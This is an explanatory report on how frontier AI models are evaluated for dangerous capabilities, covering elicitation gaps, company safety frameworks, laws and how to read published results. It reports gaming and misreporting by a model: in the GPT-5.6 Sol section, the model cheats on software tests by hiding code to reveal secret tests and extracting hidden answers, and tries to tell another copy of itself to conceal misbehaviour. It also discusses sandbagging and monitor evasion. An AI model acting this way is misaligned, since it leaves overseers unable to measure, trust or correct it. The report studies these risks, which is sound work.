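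The other assumptions are also strong, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Cyber and biological dangers may not fit on one scale. Their model assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, which rules out false successes. The estimate is the highest level a system demonstrates on any test, so a single scoring error or successful cheat could make it much too high.

### When METR could not set a ceiling for o1-preview

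In September 2024, METR reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had not outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities.

METR had about ten days with the models, which reasoned and planned well. Small changes to the scaffold produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. An evaluator in this position knows that the elicitation gap is large but can't estimate its size well. If the score doubled after a few days of work, the evaluator can't tell whether another month would add 10% or double it again.

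According to Bova and colleagues, METR also had far fewer resources for its pre-release tests than its own protocol recommended, and expected the results to be underestimates. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were similarly cautious, describing their tests of the later o1 model as a partial assessment at a particular point in time.

By the time METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had written assurances from the developer and a longer record of time horizons, so it could set a ceiling on the model's capability after about two weeks of access. The assurances and the longer record helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol.

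### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules to get a better score. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

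| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

The same runs can give very different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly once, fails twice without cheating, and passes by cheating seven times. Its success rate is 10% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if the evaluator discards them, and 80% if they count as successes. A cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly.

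Counting cheats as failures is therefore safe for a lower bound but not for a ceiling. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model never did. Discarding them left METR without data on several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

Cheating had affected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score much less. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those runs as successes raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted cheating runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard score would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considered none of Sol's three scores a robust measurement.

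The cheating can itself be evidence of capability. A model that extracts hidden source code hasn't completed the software project, but what it did may be close to what an attacker needs. An evaluator who marks such a run as a failure in software engineering should still consider it when making claims about cyber attacks.

### Why METR still ruled out full automation

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on evidence from outside its own test, comparing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities with what it knew about existing models. It judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best of those models at software and research tasks.

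The argument is that if the best existing models cannot run AI research without people, a model at about the same level probably can't either. This is a reasonable basis for ruling out a large jump to full automation, and it doesn't require METR to choose between 11.3 and 270 hours. The evidence against a smaller jump is weaker, because a new model may have departed from the past trend and because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. OpenAI also reviewed and approved METR's post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

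The conclusion also does not rule out a large effect on research. AI can greatly speed up researchers while they remain in control, as METR later found at Anthropic, and still not meet a threshold of full automation.

METR also considered whether Sol might be hiding its abilities. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported that the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible incidents might just be better at avoiding detection, and that a test before release could not settle the matter without deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing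 risks of loss of control* therefore asks for evidence about incidents inside the company, whether its agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much they speed up its research.

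## How company frameworks and laws treat uncertain results

Tests often leave open whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it and how to protect it. METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies write policies for such decisions in advance. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published one. The exact wording of a policy matters mainly when the evidence is weak, because it can determine whether the developer has to show that a model is safe or may proceed until someone shows that it is dangerous.

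### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model.

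Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks and lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some significant risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in testing | Strongest settings, best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | "Appropriate" scaffolding, inference compute and other aids |
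| Actor to imitate | The attacker in OpenAI's threat model, at the high end of expected skill | No general rule, but the weapons thresholds describe particular actors | People who are likely to build systems with the model |
| Margin | No fixed size | No fixed size | Alert thresholds below the critical levels, with no fixed distance |
| If a threshold can't be ruled out | Senior staff judge all the evidence and may ask for deeper tests | Anthropic explains its view in a public Risk Report | Staff assess how close the model is and write a response plan |

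OpenAI has the most specific rules on elicitation. For example, if it plans to release a model's weights, it expects its testers to train the model further. It also requires them to use the best available scaffolds. Testers would have to compare several to meet this requirement, because in Starace's experiments, no scaffold was best for every model.

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, so one level of elicitation won't suit both.

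Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its own evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up that research with its models. It may therefore judge a model's ability to accelerate AI research partly by how much its own work has sped up.

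### What follows from a lower bound

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving after the test. It therefore promises to account for this uncertainty, follow new techniques and repeat its evaluations as needed.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model. It sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are scores that may mean the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

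If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. OpenAI is then treating a lower bound as sufficient evidence that a model is below a limit. This is reasonable only if the indicative thresholds are low enough to allow for what the tests missed. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate and better elicitation could add 20 points, the indicative threshold should be no higher than 30%.

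OpenAI gives no rule for setting this distance. It wants its evaluations to have few false alarms (high precision) and few missed dangers (high recall). When a test is imperfect, lowering an indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, so OpenAI has to choose between these aims.

A mistaken finding can also affect later models. OpenAI says that if it finds a model to be below High capability, models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless it has reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI may therefore not fully test these later models, even if poor elicitation hid an ability in the original. Google DeepMind similarly repeats its full assessment for a new version of a model only if that version has meaningfully greater capabilities that could undermine the case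 that its risks are acceptable.

OpenAI's provision for sandbagging is the closest it comes to requiring an upper bound on a model's capability. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI may either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored without sandbagging. But sandbagging is only a "research category" in the framework, and OpenAI lists these steps as a potential response.

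### Safety margins without numbers

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below a critical level and calls the distance between them a safety buffer. The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

Google may also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sometimes a sensible correction, because a test can turn out to be much easier than the dangerous task it represents. But Google decides for itself whether the model is still far from that level, so an outsider may not be able to tell a correction from a lowered standard.

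The safeguards a company requires can also depend on its competitors. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first announce the change and confirm that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

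### Anthropic's earlier numerical rules

Anthropic used to set more exact requirements. Under its original policy of September 2023, it was supposed to test models at least every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements, explaining that specific methods could become outdated and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Evaluators had to match the effort expected of potential attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The longest interval between evaluations became six months of improvements after initial training or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first.

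Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy updates that, in the policy's first year, it completed one round of tests three days late and its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also didn't use basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

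The missing techniques could have mattered more than the late tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning improved results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. On a task with a gain that large, omitting step-by-step reasoning would have used up the sixfold buffer. Whether this happened depends on which tests lacked the technique and how much it would have helped on them.

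The 2024 policy also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, which had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply stronger safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

### Version 3 and later changes

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

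Under the recommendations, developers should still provide a "strong argument" that a model won't cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its own models every three to six months, with evidence on their capabilities and its view on whether they have crossed any thresholds. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Version 3.4 contains no testing interval tied to a model's growth and no minimum effort for elicitation.

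Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how the burden of proof has moved. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. For the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, for example, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Uncertainty about the speed does not count towards crossing the threshold, but uncertainty about the cause does, because it only has to be plausible that the automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

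In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that speed for several months. The same measurement could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

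Outside review also depends on how Anthropic resolves the uncertainty. The company must have an external expert review a Risk Report if the public version omits important information and Anthropic believes the model has crossed the AI research threshold. The requirement doesn't apply if Anthropic concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, although an outside opinion might be most useful when that conclusion is disputed. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request a review anyway.

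### What laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed legal provisions on elicitation. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools or by training the model further. They must try to avoid under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their tests should draw out at least as much capability as relevant attackers realistically could, with tools and scaffolds at least equal to those people are expected to use with the model.

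The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, including under-elicitation, and for improvements made after testing. The code doesn't prescribe its size, so two signatories could use very different margins.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves more decisions to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how hard evaluators must try to elicit capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

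This arrangement can discourage precise promises, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a commitment to a sixfold buffer than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Companies can also separate their legal duties from their wider policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU code, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. A company that departs from its broader policy therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law.

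New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to describe how they test whether a model becomes more dangerous when someone modifies it or runs it with more computing power. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which relies on the developer's own published framework.

### Precautionary treatment and positive findings

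A developer that applies stronger safeguards because it can't rule out a danger has not found that the model is dangerous. Developers have made both kinds of decision:

| Model | Date | Area | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons | Couldn't rule out the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
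| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyber | Treated as High as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI research | Threshold not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Cyber | Couldn't rule out Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Cyber | Meets the Critical threshold |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could use its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters to block help with weapons and better protection of the model's weights.

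Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards. It had little choice under its policy, because a model that may already have reached a threshold can't be sufficiently far from it. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day with ordinary safeguards.

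Anthropic was uncertain whether Opus 4 had crossed one capability threshold, but applying the safeguards for that threshold as a precaution made an exact measurement less important. The policy still required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was below the next threshold, which would require stronger safeguards.

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but treated it as High. The framework allowed this precaution but did not clearly require it, and OpenAI had no rule like Anthropic's, which required stronger safeguards for any model close to a threshold.

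OpenAI first took the same approach to cyber attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A model reaches High in this area if it can automate either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. High requires safeguards against misuse before release. It also requires safeguards against the model's misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it widely internally, because a model with strong cyber skills might get past OpenAI's monitoring.

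In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Instead, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had already promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not change its doubtful finding that the model was below the threshold, but the report made it less dependent on that finding.

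### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model with tools meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber security if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

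In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could, without human direction, find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them.

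This was OpenAI's first positive finding at the Critical level. The August statement had expressed uncertainty about the same model, so the change shows that further testing can resolve an uncertain result. For a positive finding, evaluators don't have to establish the limit of the model's capabilities, but they must show that its successes meet the definition, including the requirement that the model needs no human intervention.

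A later model's results illustrate this problem. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. These are strong results on two widely used pieces of software, but they don't by themselves show how much the researchers contributed or how the model would perform against many other critical systems.

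In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to Critical. OpenAI was therefore deciding what Critical should require when it already had a model that might have reached it. It knew more about the risk than it had in 2025, but it also had a stronger commercial interest in the decision.

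### The case for precaution

Leaving a dangerous model unprotected does far more damage than applying safeguards to a harmless one, which wastes money. If the damage would be 100 times the money wasted, effective safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Evaluators can rarely show that the chance is lower than that, since even 100 failed runs leave an upper limit of 3% on the success rate for one task.

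Precaution also lets a developer act before the science is settled. Finding out whether a model gives novices real help with a weapon may require a long laboratory study, and the model may be outdated by the time the study ends. A developer that applies safeguards early can continue the study after release and find weaknesses in the safeguards while it is still unclear whether the model is dangerous.

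The same approach changes what the developer has to prove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes between safety cases that rely on a model's inability to cause harm and those that rely on safeguards or on the model being unlikely to attempt harm. A developer that can't establish inability has to use the other arguments, and the quality of those arguments then matters more than the exact test score.

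In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that the model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI also said it held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

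Safeguards can block legitimate biological or security research. They also use computing power, and Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If developers applied every safeguard to every model that might conceivably be dangerous, they would have less money and staff for the most serious risks.

### Objections to developer discretion

A "High" rating is less informative about capability if it can mean either that a model has reached a threshold or that its developer couldn't rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex and the later GPT-5.6 Cyber both had a High rating in cyber security, although the rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was precautionary. A government that counted High models to track the danger would be counting models that had reached the threshold together with models that might not have. Developers can avoid much of this confusion by stating which kind of decision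 they made, as OpenAI did for Astra in August and September.

Developers can choose when to be cautious, which is a harder problem. Precaution at OpenAI's High level usually means releasing a model with more safeguards, but at the Critical level it could mean stopping development. A company under commercial pressure might therefore declare uncertainty about High more readily than about Critical. Astra is some evidence against this suspicion, since OpenAI acknowledged possible Critical capability before confirming it. But one case can't show how a company would act if the same admission threatened its lead over a competitor.

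Critics have argued that all these frameworks leave companies too much discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the new version was clearer but "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the added capability levels but criticised the company's continued reliance on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

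*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, so some of the vagueness is avoidable. The study judged written commitments, not what companies did, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

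Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer is the best argument for leaving developers some discretion. The company promised a number that its own methods couldn't support, and enforcing that number would have done little to improve safety. But a developer can still state which attacker it imitated, how large a margin it kept and what evidence would change its conclusion, even if it has to revise these choices for the next model.

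Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can activate safeguards without having found that a model crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4.

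## Reading a published evaluation

Company staff who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can look at the logs, budgets and failed runs behind a score. Most other readers see only a chart, an abstract or a headline. They can mistake a model's failure on a weak test for proof that it is harmless, or a narrow success for proof that it is dangerous.

### What a time horizon measures

People have often misread METR's time horizon chart in this way. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite it as proof that human-level AI is close, others who see it as a sign of coming catastrophe, and executives who have changed their companies' strategies because of it. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. In February 2026, an MIT Technology Review article by Grace Huckins called it "the most misunderstood graph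 in AI". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as particularly nuanced. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, the article quotes a METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph".

Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, listed several misreadings of time horizons. A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and the model usually finishes these tasks much faster than the person would. Running for three days also doesn't give an agent a three-day horizon, because a person might have done the same work in an hour.

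Kwa also warns against handing a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about 18% of one-hour tasks, and its chance of completing ten of them in a row is 13%. Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because they demand reliability and people can't easily check the results.

Even when mistakes are tolerable, the time saved depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of a company's 4-hour tasks and an employee redoes the rest. If the employee spends 30 minutes per task instructing the agent and checking its work, the average task needs 2.5 hours of human time instead of 4. If instructing and checking take 2 hours, the company saves no time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that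 needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

Small differences between models mean little. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy," and Kwa sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Models with 10-hour and 12-hour horizons would succeed at about 50% and 53% of 10-hour tasks. METR's suite had 228 tasks, but an evaluator would need roughly 5,000 per model to detect that difference reliably, or somewhat fewer if both models attempted the same tasks.

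The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says in a subheading that Claude Mythos still leads, but the article explains that METR trusted none of its estimates of Sol's time horizon, which ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours. METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, using a suite with only five tasks of that length. These figures can't support a ranking, because Sol's horizon could be below Mythos's or far above it.

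A horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. Even within software, a task's length may not predict whether a model succeeds. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict success, although price should roughly reflect hours of work. Kwa still doesn't know why.

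Developers can train models on any task that a program can score, by rewarding successful attempts. Kwa therefore thinks it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. Newsroom America notes that this training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Forecasts based on the chart need more assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which growth in time horizons speeds up. According to Kwa, changing how strongly it speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to guide that choice. He also thinks there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean, because METR's tasks involve no teamwork or feedback from a manager.

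Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

Some critics dismiss more than their evidence allows. Witkin argues that it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from METR's benchmark. The company records that Naam cites give good reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to real work, but they don't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

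### Three successes in ten attempts

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's two simulated networks, requires an agent to steal data from a protected database on a corporate network. McFadyen and colleagues describe an attack of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before.

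Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per run, but its three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly above the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the two models' overall averages would miss the most important difference, which is that Mythos Preview sometimes took over the whole network.

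In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This doesn't establish that the newer version is twice as reliable, because if both had the same success rate, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly between them 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, add some evidence of improvement.

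Comparisons between models depend on which version was tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same rate as the first Mythos checkpoint and half the rate of the second. Epoch AI attributes part of the dispute over Mythos to confusion between versions. Some benchmark results came from an early internal version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while participants in Anthropic's software security initiative received a much stronger one.

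The May result also appeared in The Decoder, under the headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. "All" refers to two simulations, and the model failed 4 of 10 attempts at one and 7 of 10 at the other. In both, AISI had given the agent network access and told it to attack.

The results show that the model can carry out a long attack once someone has given it access to the network, but not whether it could break in from outside or attack without instructions. The networks also had no defenders, but AISI plans to add live monitoring and incident response to later simulations.

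A success rate of 3 in 10 is also high enough to matter, because an attacker could keep trying on an undefended network. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

### A laboratory trial with no clear effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

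The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

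The result is too uncertain to support a claim that AI doesn't help novices. Only nine people completed the sequence, and the AI group would have been ahead with two more completions. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

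To learn more from the data, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in the trial, including basic pipetting and a measurement of RNA. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval happens to have the same upper limit as the first, but it describes a single typical task instead of the whole core sequence.

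The interval includes zero effect and even a 25% reduction, so it would be wrong to report this result as a 42% improvement. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. The result is mainly useful as evidence against a very large effect, because a threefold increase falls outside the interval, though a doubling is well inside it.

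Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant, but excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance between the groups that random assignment creates.

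The trial measured what beginners got out of the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More intensive use didn't predict success at growing cells, so using the models more might not have helped. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

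Hong and colleagues used the leading models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with their safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5, the newest model in the trial, became available only in about the last two weeks and was six months old when the study was published in February 2026. The researchers caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate, or for models connected to better tools. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so even the participants who finished had not shown they could carry out a whole project alone.

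### Studies of outdated models

Many academic papers describe models that are further out of date. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured this delay in *Frontier Lag*, an audit released in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched a database of research papers and used a language model to sort 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 papers tested a named language model on an applied task, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education, science or a mixed category of other fields.

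For each paper with enough information, one study compared the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In about 9% of the papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. This count includes papers that named only "ChatGPT", which the study usually treated as GPT-3.5.

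The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52. The models lagged in every version of the analysis, but 10.45 is a rough estimate.

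Missing details about elicitation make the papers harder to interpret. Among full texts that tested models able to reason before answering, only 21% stated whether this mode was on. Among those that tested models able to use tools, only 6% stated whether the model had any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader working on policy could therefore read that AI fails at medical diagnosis when the study tested a cheap model with no tools.

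A conclusion based on an older model may still be true. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. An old model is therefore as good a reason to question a positive conclusion as a negative one. Their audit covered ordinary applied research, so its figures don't apply to dangerous capability evaluations, which often test models before release.

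The audit includes an illustration, based on a programming benchmark, in which nine successive downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The researchers estimated six of these steps from other comparisons, and the three they could measure directly also involve a change to an older model. Readers could easily mistake the total drop for a single model's elicitation gap and so greatly overstate that gap.

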